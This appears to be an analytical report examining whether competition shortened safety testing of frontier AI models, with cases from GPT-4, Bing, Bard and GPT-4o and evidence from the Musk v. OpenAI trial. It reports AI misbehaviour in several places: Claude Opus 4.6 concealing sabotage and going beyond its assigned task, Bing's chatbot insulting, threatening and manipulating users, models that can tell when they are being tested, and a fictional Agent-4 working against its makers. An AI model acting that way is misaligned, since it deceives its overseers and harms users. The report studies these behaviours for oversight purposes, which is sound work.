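# Did commercial competition shorten the safety testing of frontier AI models? The evidence from 2023 to 2026

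## What is tested before a model is released, and what the claim about competition says

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available when it is built. A handful of companies build these models, including OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude) and Google DeepMind. Before releasing a new model, these companies run safety checks on it, known as pre-deployment testing. The checks require staff, computing power and above all time, during which a rival may release its own model first. Many who write about the dangers of advanced AI therefore assume that competition shortens the testing.

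The inference is plausible, and because it concerns how much time and money companies spend on testing, the record of releases can support it or count against it. Judging that record requires some knowledge of what the testing consists of, because a company can drop some parts without much loss, while dropping others means it learns less about its model.

### From training to release

Developers train a model in two broad stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text. In post-training, developers shape it into an assistant that follows instructions and refuses some of them. They save versions during training, called checkpoints or snapshots, and an earlier checkpoint may behave differently from the released model. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 (2026) describes testing several snapshots during training and basing the final judgement on the release candidate, with the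 trend across earlier snapshots as further evidence. Some tests also use a "helpful-only" version without safeguards, because a refusal gives little evidence of whether the model could have answered.

The length of a "testing window", the time between testers getting access to a model and its release, therefore depends on which checkpoint is counted as the start. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026), a LessWrong post that proposes a compulsory waiting period, lists three possible starting points: the first checkpoint, the final one, or any that sufficiently resembles the model the company ends up deploying. Depending on which it used, a developer could truthfully report two months or five days for the same release.

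Some tests take much more time and staff than others. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could give serious help with, for example, biological weapons, cyberattacks or autonomous AI research. For Opus 5, Anthropic set two long virology tasks, on which the model scored 0.802 and 0.872. The company treats anything above 0.80 as notable. In another test, the model had up to two hours to analyse and design RNA sequences, and Anthropic compared its results with those of 57 people from the top of the US job market for machine learning in biology. Computers can run tests like these on every checkpoint. An uplift trial is slower because it compares people who attempt a task with the model's help against people who use ordinary sources, and somebody has to recruit and supervise the participants.

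An alignment evaluation tests whether a model does what its developers and users intend, including whether it deceives, cheats or oversteps its instructions. In Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5, these evaluations cover sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear), the ability to sabotage work, and evaluation awareness (whether the model can tell that it is being tested). A model that can tell may behave well only because it is being tested. Some faults also take time to appear, and annawang points to problems that short tests tend to miss, involving memory, very long tasks and large groups of cooperating agents.

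Red-teaming means having people or programs attack a model to find harmful behaviour. The attackers mislead it, assign it roles and rephrase their questions. According to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, a model may answer a first question properly but give dangerous information after a user gradually changes the context, so testing one prompt per topic is not enough.

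Companies do most of the testing themselves, and outside bodies do some of it. These include METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, Apollo Research, which looks for deception, and government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes access periods for outside evaluators that range from none before release, to less than a week, to more than 20 business days. With more days, evaluators can design tests for the particular model, rerun them and debug their own set-up, which lowers the risk that a dangerous ability goes unnoticed. The paper also describes drawbacks for the developer, which must assign staff to support the evaluators and may find that a long evaluation conflicts with its release schedule.

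In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations for longer, "embedded" assessments inside the company. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo Research will have six people there for four months. They will assess models during training and internal use, so the four months are not a testing period for any one launch. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors have very narrow scopes and cannot read the company's internal messages.

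Each leading developer has a safety framework, its published rules on which capabilities require which safeguards. Some of these rules make allowance for what rivals do. The final internal decision to release a model consists largely of checking the test results against the framework. The developer then publishes a system card, which describes the model's tests, risks and safeguards, normally on the day of release. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that the model had become better at concealing sabotage and more likely to go beyond its assigned task when operating a computer, and that the company judged that neither change affected its decision to deploy.

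### Elicitation, or why one test can take weeks

A model that fails a single attempt at a long hacking task by itself may still be capable of it, because the fault may lie in the test set-up. Testers therefore try to draw out the model's full ability, a process they call elicitation. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) defines the target as the score the model would reach with about as much enhancement as a motivated bad actor would carry out, through further training, better prompts or more computing time per answer.

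METR's (2024) elicitation guidelines describe the work in steps. Evaluators first give the model basic extra training in following instructions and using tools, and connect it to software that lets it run commands, see the output and keep track of a long task. They then run it on practice tasks and examine why it failed. Some failures have trivial causes, such as a bug that cuts off the instructions, a refusal on ethical grounds, or an answer submitted unchecked with plenty of budget left. METR calls these failures spurious and wants all of them fixed, since an attacker could fix them too. Other failures are real, as when the model misunderstands a difficult technical concept and there is no obvious remedy. A third group involves trade-offs, where a fix that helps on one task would hurt on another. For example, an agent that checks every step may run out of budget.

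The evaluators fix what they can and rerun the practice tasks. They repeat this until no spurious failures remain and they have either addressed every major cause of failure or addressed the top five and seen new ones take their place. They then move to the real test set, where they again fix or discount spurious failures. They read every run in which the model fell short of the best score, record what went wrong, and declare that they know of no easy way to improve the result dramatically.

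METR estimated that a small team with some experience and its equipment ready could "hopefully" do this within a month, though the work would still be labour-intensive. METR described its guidelines as somewhat informed guesses and had not yet run a full evaluation using them.

*Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, cites METR's finding that on certain multi-step tasks, differences in elicitation changed the results much more than differences between model versions. That evidence is old and narrow. It comes from early experiments in which METR tested agents built from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on an assortment of moderately easy tasks, and METR warned that the choice of tasks may have inflated the effect.

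Elicitation also has no natural end, since there is always some way to improve the score, as *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* acknowledges. How much effort is appropriate is still an open question. A developer in a hurry can therefore stop at almost any point and still have a result that looks finished. Stopping early usually makes the score too low, so the model looks safer than it is.

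### The claim about competition

Stories of AI catastrophe often combine a race between developers with misaligned systems, whose goals differ from those their makers intended. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) tells such a story month by month. Its fictional American leader, OpenBrain, gives outside evaluators one week with a model called Agent-3-mini before releasing it. Two months later, OpenBrain's safety team finds signs that the stronger Agent-4 is working against the company, and asks to shelve it until further tests can explain them. The managers hesitate because DeepCent, a Chinese project, is "just two months behind", and in the "race" ending a committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. In this story, testing turns up the warning signs, but the race prevents the pause and the further tests. The rival that tips the decision is a state-backed project, so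 the story lends little support to the idea that ordinary commercial rivalry would have the same effect.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) asserts that, among firms, "racing reduces time available for alignment research and safety testing". It describes a collective-action problem in which one company cuts its testing to launch sooner, the others do the same to keep their places, and all end up with less safety work than they wanted and much the same ranking as before. It states that developers often cut short planned evaluations in response to a rival's announcement, but its example is the spread of social-media recommendation algorithms. It also gives drug companies as a counterexample. They compete hard but rarely race to the bottom on safety, because regulators, courts and customers punish those that do.

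Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, are more cautious. They accept that competition can lead to earlier deployment and less evaluation, and they cite game-theoretic models and experiments on this. But they deny that it always does, since liability, coordination and the commercial value of a reliable product can all have the opposite effect. They write that the effects on evaluation and timing "need to be established within the setting being assessed".

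To show that competition shortened alignment testing for a given release, four things must be true. First, the company expected to lose users, revenue, investment or staff if a rival released first. Second, that pressure changed a date or a budget. Third, testers did less testing than they would otherwise have done as a result. Fourth, some of the missing alignment work would have shown whether the model deceives, cheats or oversteps its instructions. A cut that affects only tests for misuse can be serious, but it is a different danger from the one in *AI 2027*.

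An invented case shows how competition can bring a launch forward without shortening testing. A company called Larkfield has its final checkpoint ready on 4 May. It plans to test the model for four weeks, until 29 May, and launch it on 30 June, using June to prepare server capacity, translations and publicity. On 1 June a rival announces a launch for 11 June, and Larkfield's chief executive moves her own to 10 June. Newspapers correctly report that the company rushed its model out 20 days early to beat a competitor. But the testers had finished on 29 May as planned, and Larkfield gave up three weeks of preparation by its engineers and marketing staff.

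If the final checkpoint instead arrives on 1 June, with testing due to run until 26 June, the same announcement and new launch date leave nine days for work the company had planned to do over nearly four weeks. The company has then cut its testing, unless tests on earlier checkpoints fill the gap. The last link still fails if the testers spend those nine days on alignment and drop a trial on biological weapons.

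A short testing window in June proves little by itself, because the company may always have planned to test for nine days. An outside observer would need the testing plan to tell whether competition shortened the testing.

### Other reasons why testing might shrink

Six other explanations compete with the racing one:

- Automated tests do in hours what took people weeks. OpenAI offered this defence when critics complained about its model o3 in April 2025.
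- Smaller steps between models leave less to find out. Anthropic ran no expert red-teaming on biological and chemical weapons and no uplift trials for Opus 5, on the ground that the model did not go beyond the capabilities of its earlier Mythos 5.
- Experience makes testers faster. METR's one-month estimate assumes it.
- Companies move testing into the training period, or continue it after release, so that the days just before launch no longer hold most of it.
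- A company may need revenue, to pay for computing power or to satisfy investors, whether or not any particular rival is close.
- Some managers push for early launches as a matter of style, and would do so in a market of one.

These explanations affect different parts of the claim. Automation, smaller steps and experience could have reduced the days of testing without reducing the knowledge gained. Revenue needs or management style could have made testing worse, but then the cause would not be a rival. Tests during training can replace work before the launch, but tests postponed until after release leave users with a model that nobody has finished examining.

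### How much each kind of source can show

Sworn testimony ranks highest here because witnesses who lie under oath risk prosecution, and opposing lawyers can press them about motive, which no other source covers so directly. Witnesses still misremember events from years before, and they often favor one side in the dispute.

Company documents come next, and their value as evidence varies. Internal schedules and messages from the time are the best evidence of the testing plan, but they seldom become public except through courts or leaks. Published system cards are good evidence of which tests the company ran but poor evidence of which it dropped. A company also has little reason to write in a system card that it hurried because of a competitor, so an admission against its interest deserves more weight than a reassurance.

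Former staff who speak under their own names risk their reputations, and readers can check what post they held and when. Someone from the safety team may know exactly which tests the company cancelled but not have been present when executives chose the release date. Some former staff have a grievance, while others hold shares in the company or have signed a contract that limits what they may disclose.

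Anonymous staff quoted in the press rank lower because readers cannot check any of that. When several of them independently give a reporter the same dates, the dates are probably right. Their account of why the company chose those dates is less reliable, since people who disliked a decision tend to assume a bad motive for it.

Allegations in lawsuits rank last as evidence. A complaint presents one side's case before anyone has tested it, and may rest on press reports that are already part of the record. A lawsuit provides stronger evidence when it forces the disclosure of documents or produces sworn testimony.

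## GPT-4, Bing and Bard, 2022 to 2023

Comparisons of how long companies test their models usually start with GPT-4. OpenAI finished training the model in August 2022 and released it on 14 March 2023. In the system card in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company wrote that it "spent six months on safety research, risk assessment, and iteration" before the launch.

The six-month figure for GPT-4's safety work is approximate. An earlier version of the system card gave eight months. The technical report gives six, with a footnote saying that some work, such as safety tests of earlier checkpoints, began before then. About seven months passed between the end of training and release. OpenAI also dates its internal adversarial testing of the launch version to 10 March 2023, four days before release, although it had already tested several similar versions. The six months therefore cover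 work on a model that OpenAI kept changing, and part of that time went into fixing faults rather than finding them. Comparing GPT-4's six months with the few days of testing that a later model's final checkpoint received would exaggerate the decline.

### What OpenAI did in the six months

OpenAI began recruiting outside experts in August 2022 and eventually engaged more than 50, in fields including chemistry, nuclear risk, cybersecurity, law and alignment research. They attacked an early version of GPT-4 that had been trained to follow instructions but had few safeguards, and then later versions with safeguards in development. OpenAI used their findings to build automated tests of how often each version produced hate speech, self-harm advice or instructions for crime. It then retrained the model to refuse such requests. In one method, GPT-4 itself graded each answer against a written description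 of a good refusal, and the model was rewarded accordingly.

According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, this work cut the model's tendency to answer requests for forbidden content by 82% compared with GPT-3.5. OpenAI still described its models as "quite brittle" after such training and wrote that the expert red-teaming was not a comprehensive evaluation. One of the outside testers later recounted that the first version he used would help plan a terrorist attack without objection, and that a "safety" version he saw afterwards was almost the same. He took his concerns to a member of OpenAI's board, whom he urged to try GPT-4. His account concerns versions from before the launch, so it is evidence of how late the improvement came but little evidence about the model that users received.

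The Federation of American Scientists' *How Do OpenAI's Efforts To Make GPT-4 "Safer" Stack Up* describes a growing worry after GPT-4's release that risk work like OpenAI's was not enough to prevent large-scale misinformation, misuse or catastrophic accidents. An open letter signed by prominent researchers and industry leaders called for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4.

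### The forecasters' advice on delay

The GPT-4 system card briefly discusses "acceleration risk", OpenAI's term for the danger that racing between developers would lower safety standards, spread bad norms and bring powerful AI sooner. OpenAI gave this concern as one of its reasons for spending six months on safety before the launch. A footnote quotes the company's charter, in which OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that came close to building human-level AI first.

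OpenAI also hired forecasters chosen for their records in forecasting competitions. It asked them how changes to the launch, such as its date, its publicity or the way the model was sold, would affect measurable signs of acceleration. They predicted that delaying GPT-4 by a further six months would reduce acceleration, as would announcing it more quietly than GPT-3. OpenAI added that recent launches had shown that quiet publicity has limited effect when a new ability is striking and easy for anyone to try. A separate assessment found that GPT-4's international effect would most likely come through higher demand for competing products in other countries. OpenAI called its forecasting methods experimental.

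The passage is credible because a company gains little by publishing a forecast that its own launch will speed up a race. It is narrower than some readers assume, though. The forecasters were predicting how other developers would react to GPT-4, which has no bearing on whether GPT-4 itself needed six more months of tests. The passage also gives no sign that a rival had made OpenAI bring its date forward. On the four links, there was plenty of rivalry around GPT-4's release but no known change of date.

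### Bing: GPT-4 in public before its announcement

The products launched around GPT-4 had less time for testing. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, using a model from the older GPT-3.5 series. The New York Times reported in February 2023 that OpenAI's managers had worried that rivals would release chatbots before GPT-4 was ready, and that staff had built ChatGPT in about two weeks. Helen Toner, who was on OpenAI's board at the time of the launch, testified in 2026 that the board learned of it from social media (Daily Journal, *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*, 2026).

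Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, unveiled a chatbot in its Bing search engine on 7 February 2023 and confirmed on 14 March that the chatbot had been running on GPT-4. Members of the public whom Microsoft admitted from a waiting list had therefore been using a version of GPT-4 for five weeks before OpenAI announced the model. They already had access when OpenAI ran its adversarial tests of 10 March on its own launch version.

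Within days of its release, Bing's chatbot told Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. Other users published exchanges in which it insulted them, threatened them or insisted on the wrong year. Microsoft said that chats of 15 or more questions could lead the model to respond in a tone its designers had not intended. On 17 February it limited users to five questions per conversation and 50 a day.

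Microsoft was open about its rivalry with Google. Satya Nadella, its chief executive, said in a February 2023 interview that he wanted people to know he had made Google "dance". In April, the New York Times published part of an email in which Sam Schillace, a technical executive at Microsoft, told colleagues that it would be a fatal error at that moment to worry about things the company could fix later. He argued that whoever introduced a product first would win in the long run, and that the gap between first and second might be weeks. Schillace sent the email in March, after Bing's launch, so it is evidence of the company's attitude but not of how Microsoft chose the February launch date.

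The same report described warnings from Microsoft's own ethicists, some ten months before, that the technology behind a planned chatbot could spread disinformation and weaken critical thinking. The warnings show that Microsoft planned a chatbot well before ChatGPT existed, so ChatGPT cannot have been the only reason for Bing's chatbot. Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, replied that six years of work on AI ethics had allowed the company to move "nimbly and thoughtfully". Microsoft also pointed out that it had limited the first release and built filters against hateful content.

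Microsoft's testing plan for Bing has never become public, so outsiders cannot compare the tests it intended to run with those it ran. This makes it hard to tell whether the company skipped tests because of the race. Bing's faults concerned how the model treated its own users, which makes them closer to alignment failures than to misuse. They appeared in long conversations, which short tests tend to miss. This suggests that Microsoft either tried too few long conversations or saw the behaviour and launched anyway, accepting a known fault.

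### Bard: reviewers overruled

Google had built capable chatbots before ChatGPT but had kept them from the public. In December 2022 its managers declared an internal "code red" in response to ChatGPT. Google announced a competitor, Bard, on 6 February 2023, one day before Microsoft's Bing event. Google's publicity for Bard contained an error about the James Webb Space Telescope, and on 8 February Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about $100 billion in market value. Google opened Bard to users in the United States and Britain on 21 March, a week after GPT-4's release.

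In April 2023 Bloomberg reported, based on internal documents and interviews with 18 current and former Google workers, that Google had asked employees to try Bard shortly before the launch. One called it "a pathological liar". Another found that it regularly gave advice on landing a plane that would end in a crash, and a third that its answers on scuba diving would probably cause serious injury or death. In February an employee had posted a message to an internal group asking the company not to launch a product that was "worse than useless". Nearly 7,000 people viewed the message.

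Two members of the Google team that reviewed AI products concluded that Bard was not ready. The New York Times and Bloomberg reported that Jen Gennai, who led the team, overruled them. According to the Times, she also edited their document to remove the recommendation against launching and play down the risks. Gennai disputed this. She told the Times that the reviewers were not supposed to give an opinion on whether to proceed because Bard was an experiment, and that she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and added risks to the list. She told Bloomberg that a wider group of senior staff had judged a limited, experimental launch appropriate, with further training, stronger guardrails and disclaimers. A Google spokesman said responsible AI remained a top priority for the company.

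Bloomberg's account of a meeting soon after the code red is more direct evidence about standards. Google scored products for readiness in several categories. Gennai told her team that child safety would still require a full score, but that a product might launch with 80 or 85% on fairness instead of 99%. If the account is right, a manager lowered a threshold within weeks of a rival's success, citing the need for speed.

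Bard is therefore the clearest of the 2023 cases for the first two links. Google's managers hurried to respond to a named rival, and the responsible team knew it. On the third link, the evidence differs slightly from the usual story, because employees did test Bard and found faults, but managers gave the results less weight. The testers complained of false and dangerous advice. None of them reported that Bard deliberately deceived its users or exceeded its instructions, and nobody has described an alignment evaluation that Google planned for Bard and then dropped.

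### The India test

OpenAI and Microsoft had set up a joint committee, the Deployment Safety Board, to review models before they reached users. Two episodes involving this board came up in the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, and press reports have sometimes treated them as one.

The earlier episode took place before GPT-4's release, when Microsoft tested a version of the model with users in India, through Bing, without the board's approval. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI from 2021 to 2024, cited the test in her trial evidence as a case in which the company had bypassed its own review. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of the journalist Keach Hagey's book about OpenAI's chief executive, adds that Altman did not tell OpenAI's directors about the test. Microsoft confirmed in June 2024 that small Bing tests had used an early version of the model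 that became GPT-4 and that the board had not reviewed them first.

According to the same summary, Altman told the directors in the winter of 2022 that the joint committee had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, but Toner later learned that it had approved only one.

The missed review is about as well established as anything in this period, because a former employee gave sworn evidence of it and Microsoft admitted it. No witness has said that a rival's plans led Microsoft to skip the review. Both companies wanted to be early with a new kind of search engine, so impatience is a plausible cause, but carelessness or poor communication between them would explain it equally well. The amount of testing lost is also hard to measure, because the public record does not show what the board would have examined. A small trial with real users can count as a form of testing,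 but the board was meant to check the model before any such trial.

### Altman's claim about GPT-4 Turbo

The later episode concerned GPT-4 Turbo, a faster and cheaper successor that OpenAI released in November 2023. Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, gave evidence by video deposition on 6 May 2026. *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting* (Dupré, 2026) reports that Murati said Altman had told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to go without the safety board's review. When a lawyer asked whether she believed he was telling the truth, she answered "no." In Hagey's earlier account, Murati checked with the company's top lawyer, who denied having said it.

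Natasha McCauley, who sat on OpenAI's board from 2018 until she resigned in November 2023, gave similar testimony in her own recorded deposition and identified the model as GPT-4 Turbo. Her knowledge was probably second-hand, since Altman had spoken to Murati.

Sarkari Forms' *Sam Altman had a bad day in court*, a repost of a Business Insider trial report, confuses the GPT-4 Turbo episode with the India test. It reports McCauley as saying that Altman wrongly claimed legal clearance for GPT-4 Turbo to skip review "before its launch in India". Microsoft ran the India test earlier, using an early GPT-4. The sentence suggests that OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo in India with no review and that Altman lied to make this possible, but the testimony supports two separate and smaller claims.

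The trial testimony does not settle whether the board reviewed GPT-4 Turbo, so it would be wrong to list the model among those released unreviewed. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, contended that Altman had released it without a safety review, but Piedmont Exedra reported from the courtroom that he did so in a question to David Schizer, an expert on nonprofit governance who was there to give opinions on the assumption that Molo's facts were true. Schizer's reply, that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe, is therefore not evidence that OpenAI skipped the review. Murati's evidence, if believed, establishes that Altman made a false statement about clearance. But she disbelieved him and asked the lawyers, and as chief technology officer she could still have sent the model to the board.

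### Who the witnesses were, and what the jury decided

Musk co-founded OpenAI, left it, and in 2024 sued the company, Altman, its president Greg Brockman and Microsoft, accusing them of betraying OpenAI's charitable purpose. He sought $150 billion in damages, payable to OpenAI's charitable arm. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026) notes that a win could also help his own AI company, xAI, by hindering OpenAI's commercial ambitions. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) reported that he presented himself in court as a leading advocate of AI safety, while OpenAI argued that he had accepted a for-profit company when he thought he could control it.

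Musk's lawyers chose their witnesses and questions to prove that OpenAI had abandoned its mission and that Altman was dishonest. They had no reason to ask whether a Google or Anthropic launch had shortened testing by a week, so the testimony provides much stronger evidence of skipped procedures than of competitive motive.

Campbell made several concessions that hurt the side that had called her. She said xAI's approach to safety was probably inferior. She explained that she had signed the staff letter demanding Altman's return after the board dismissed him in November 2023 because she feared OpenAI's employees would otherwise move to Microsoft, which she thought even less likely to care about safety. Under cross-examination she accepted that building commercial AI products required huge amounts of computing power of the kind Microsoft supplied, but said this was "not necessarily needed to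 achieve the mission". These answers make her more believable. Her main complaint, that OpenAI had turned from research towards products and then dissolved its long-term safety teams, concerns the company's priorities over several years, not a particular launch.

Murati's position was also mixed. She accused Altman of creating chaos, but she had wanted him to remain chief executive because she thought OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart". She now runs her own AI company. Shivon Zilis, a former director who testified that the board had "voiced extreme concern" about not being told of ChatGPT's release, works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children. Altman told the court that he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson", as quoted in Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*, and that only a for-profit structure could raise the money needed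 for safe and powerful AI.

*Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026) reports that the nine jurors took less than two hours in May 2026 to find that Musk had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed the case. The verdict therefore settles nothing about the safety board, since the jurors did not need to decide whether Altman had misled Murati or whether anyone had wrongly bypassed a review. It also does not change the weight of the sworn testimony.

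### How much alignment testing there was to lose

Toner said in her deposition that making AI models is "more like alchemy than chemistry" and that no settled method existed for testing whether they were safe. Lopatto (2026), who followed the trial for The Verge, noted that Toner described the safety board's methods as becoming "somewhat less slapdash" over time. This matters for the fourth link because a review that the board skipped in 2022 was probably cruder than the word "review" suggests today.

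The GPT-4 system card supports her view. It names twelve areas of risk, among them hate speech, privacy, disinformation, weapons and economic effects. Only one, the "potential for risky emergent behaviors", is close to alignment. To assess it, OpenAI relied on the Alignment Research Center, whose testing team later became METR, for a preliminary evaluation of whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources without human help. The centre concluded that it probably could not yet do so. This was mainly a test of ability. OpenAI described nothing like the checks for sabotage or for awareness of being tested that take up much of the system cards published three years later. If OpenAI had spent a full year testing GPT-4 with the same methods, it would have learned more about misuse and bias, but perhaps little more about whether the model's goals matched those of its makers.

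Bing is the most likely exception. Holding a long conversation with a chatbot takes no special method, and Roose needed only one evening to find behaviour that Microsoft then restrained by limiting the number of questions. Microsoft has not published its testers' findings. Knowing whether they held such conversations before February 2023, and anything they reported, would settle whether the race with Google reduced alignment testing there.

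## GPT-4o: the launch of May 2024 and the update of April 2025

OpenAI announced GPT-4o, a model that handles text, images and sound together, on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's developer conference, Google I/O, began. People close to OpenAI have told reporters that the company picked the date to get ahead of Google, and that this left safety staff about a week for tests they wanted to spend longer on. OpenAI denies that it chose the date to get ahead of Google, but has conceded part of the claim about testing.

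### The weeks before 13 May

The Washington Post published the first detailed account of GPT-4o's safety testing on 12 July 2024, and the Sun Journal carried it in full. Three people familiar with the tests spoke to the Post anonymously, as did a member of OpenAI's preparedness team, who defended the company. That team runs the tests required by OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which at the time covered four areas: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and a model's ability to act on its own. GPT-4o was the company's first big chance to apply the framework.

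By April OpenAI's leaders were planning to launch in May. The preparedness representative saw that time would be tight and agreed a "fallback plan" with leaders including Mira Murati. If the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the preparedness team had already tested. A few weeks before the launch, the team began rehearsing. It arranged for human evaluators in several cities to stand ready, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars, so that testing could begin as soon as the model arrived. It also warned the Safety Advisory Group, the internal panel that reviews the results, that there would be little time to analyse them.

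OpenAI invited employees to a launch party before the testing had begun. One of the anonymous sources complained that the company had planned the party "prior to knowing if it was safe to launch". This is weak evidence, since companies book parties in advance and, according to the Post, the staff expected the model to pass. The fallback plan is more informative, because under it a bad result would have changed the version that OpenAI launched but not the launch date.

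The Post reported that the tests took one week. Kahn, Goldman and Hays (2024), in *Before Mira Murati’s surprise exit from OpenAI, staff grumbled its o1 model*, reported nine days, which would mean that testing began around 4 May if it continued until the launch. One of their sources said that staff worked more than 20 hours a day. The safety teams pleaded with Murati for more time. She had sometimes delayed earlier launches at their request, over the objections of the commercial teams, but this time she told them the date could not change. On the day of the launch, the teams had not entirely finished or verified their tests, though their preliminary view was that the model was safe to release.

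The Wall Street Journal had reported parts of this timeline a few days earlier, and Kahn and her co-authors confirmed those parts with several sources of their own. Slashdot's *Turning OpenAI Into a Real Business Is Tearing It Apart* summarises the Journal's article.

If staff did work 20-hour days for nine days, each of them worked 180 hours, or four and a half ordinary weeks. In that case, OpenAI lost less testing than it would have with nine days of normal hours. A tired team probably first loses the chance to check a result twice, rerun a test that gave an odd answer, or improve the set-up. METR roughly estimated that proper elicitation would take a small team with its equipment ready up to a month.

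### OpenAI's replies

OpenAI spokeswoman Lindsey Held told the Post that the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", though it recognised that the launch had been stressful for its teams. She pointed to extensive internal and external tests, and to multimedia features that the company had held back to continue its safety work. The preparedness representative said a week had been enough to complete the tests, but admitted that the timing had been "squeezed" and that the approach was "just not the best way to do it". His team had told itself not to do it again. Held said OpenAI had committed to allocating more time in future.

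The two replies are compatible, because a team can complete every planned test and still do some of them badly. The representative's reply is stronger evidence, because he conceded the critics' main point while defending his own team. His concession also supports the claim that OpenAI did less testing than it otherwise would have, since a company satisfied with a week would have no reason to promise longer. Five Democratic senators, led by Brian Schatz, wrote to Altman ten days after the Post's report to ask how OpenAI would meet its public safety commitments, according to ITPro Today's *Senate Democrats Demand OpenAI Detail Efforts To Make Its AI Safe* (2024).

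The evidence supports Held's point about the multimedia features. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), more than 100 outside red-teamers worked on successive versions from early March to late June, mainly on risks that speech introduced. The Decoder reported in July that users would not get the voice feature until the autumn (*OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni*). OpenAI also wrote in the card that it had run its framework tests throughout training, with a final sweep before launch. The "single week" was thus the last stage of testing on a model that red-teamers had already been testing for two months, and it is not comparable to the six months counted for GPT-4.

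It is harder to establish whether Google caused the hurry. Kahn and her co-authors report that OpenAI knew Google would present new AI features at its conference and preview a model similar to GPT-4o. Their sources said OpenAI scheduled its event for 13 May to draw attention away from Google. OpenAI answered that only its safety and readiness processes determine its release dates. That is hard to reconcile with the fact that its safety team asked for more time and did not get it, so the sources' account is more believable.

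Their account does not establish when OpenAI would otherwise have launched the model. No OpenAI schedule from before the company learned of Google's plans has become public. The testers also had to wait for the model, so a late finish to training may have shortened testing as much as an early launch did. Google's conference probably determined the launch date and so shortened testing by an unknown number of days.

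Kahn and her co-authors found a different pressure behind OpenAI's next major model, o1, which was unveiled on 12 September 2024. One source said that Altman pushed to release it almost as soon as it was trained, largely to convince investors in a new funding round that OpenAI was still ahead of its competitors. The source said that staff who thought o1 was not safe or consistent enough lost the argument, and that the post-training team was still refining the model after its release. Two members of the safety committee of OpenAI's board, Zico Kolter and Paul Nakasone, defended the release as an example of rigorous evaluation. In this case the competitive pressure came from investors comparing OpenAI with its rivals, not from a competitor's launch date.

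### The persuasion rating and the late system card

OpenAI published the GPT-4o system card on 8 August 2024, 87 days after the launch. Until then, users of the text version had no published account of how the company had tested it. The delay may have been related to the voice feature, which takes up most of the card and which few users had yet received.

In the card, OpenAI rated the model low in three of the four areas and "borderline medium" in persuasion. To test persuasion by text, OpenAI measured how far articles and chatbots produced with GPT-4o changed people's opinions on political topics, compared with articles by professional writers. The AI versions were no more persuasive overall, but they beat the human ones in three of twelve cases, which put the model marginally over the threshold for medium that OpenAI had set in advance. To test voice, OpenAI surveyed more than 3,800 people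 in US states without a close Senate race. The model's audio clips shifted opinion 78% as much as human recordings did, and its conversations shifted opinion 65% as much as conversations with a person, so the voice rating was low. The overall rating is the highest of the four, so it was medium.

Under its framework at the time, OpenAI could not release a model rated "high" until safeguards had brought the rating down to medium, so a dispute over GPT-4o's persuasion rating mattered. One of the sources told Kahn and her co-authors that a safety researcher discovered after the launch that GPT-4o seemed to exceed the company's persuasion threshold, and told colleagues that the true rating might be high. OpenAI replied that the higher ratings came from a methodological flaw in those later tests and did not reflect the model's actual risk. It added that hundreds of millions of people had since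 used the model safely.

Outsiders cannot settle this, because OpenAI has not published the disputed tests. Its explanation may well be right, since studies of persuasion are noisy and twelve comparisons are few. But by OpenAI's own account, staff were producing conflicting ratings in the category with the highest score when the public already had the model. More time before the launch would at least have let them find the flaw before release.

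The card also contains the results of two outside evaluators, METR and Apollo Research, which tested GPT-4o only after OpenAI had released the text version. METR ran the model on 86 long tasks and found no significant increase in autonomous ability over GPT-4. Apollo tested whether the model had the abilities needed for scheming, which it defines as an AI gaming the people or systems that oversee it to reach a goal. The model reasoned well about other people's beliefs in question-and-answer tests but performed poorly when it had to act, and Apollo thought it was unlikely to be capable of catastrophic scheming.

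Apollo's work came closest to an alignment evaluation in this episode, but it came too late to affect the launch. No source reports that OpenAI had planned it for an earlier date and dropped it. The tests that staff rushed in May were mostly about misuse. Even the autonomy test, in which the model failed all 100 attempts at copying itself and acquiring resources, measured what the model could do, not what it tended to do. The GPT-4o launch is therefore weak evidence for the fourth link, although it is good evidence for the first three.

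### What Leike, the letter-writers and Saunders claimed

Several people left OpenAI or publicly criticised it in the same months. Writers often cite their statements alongside the reports about the week of testing, but the statements do not all support the same conclusions.

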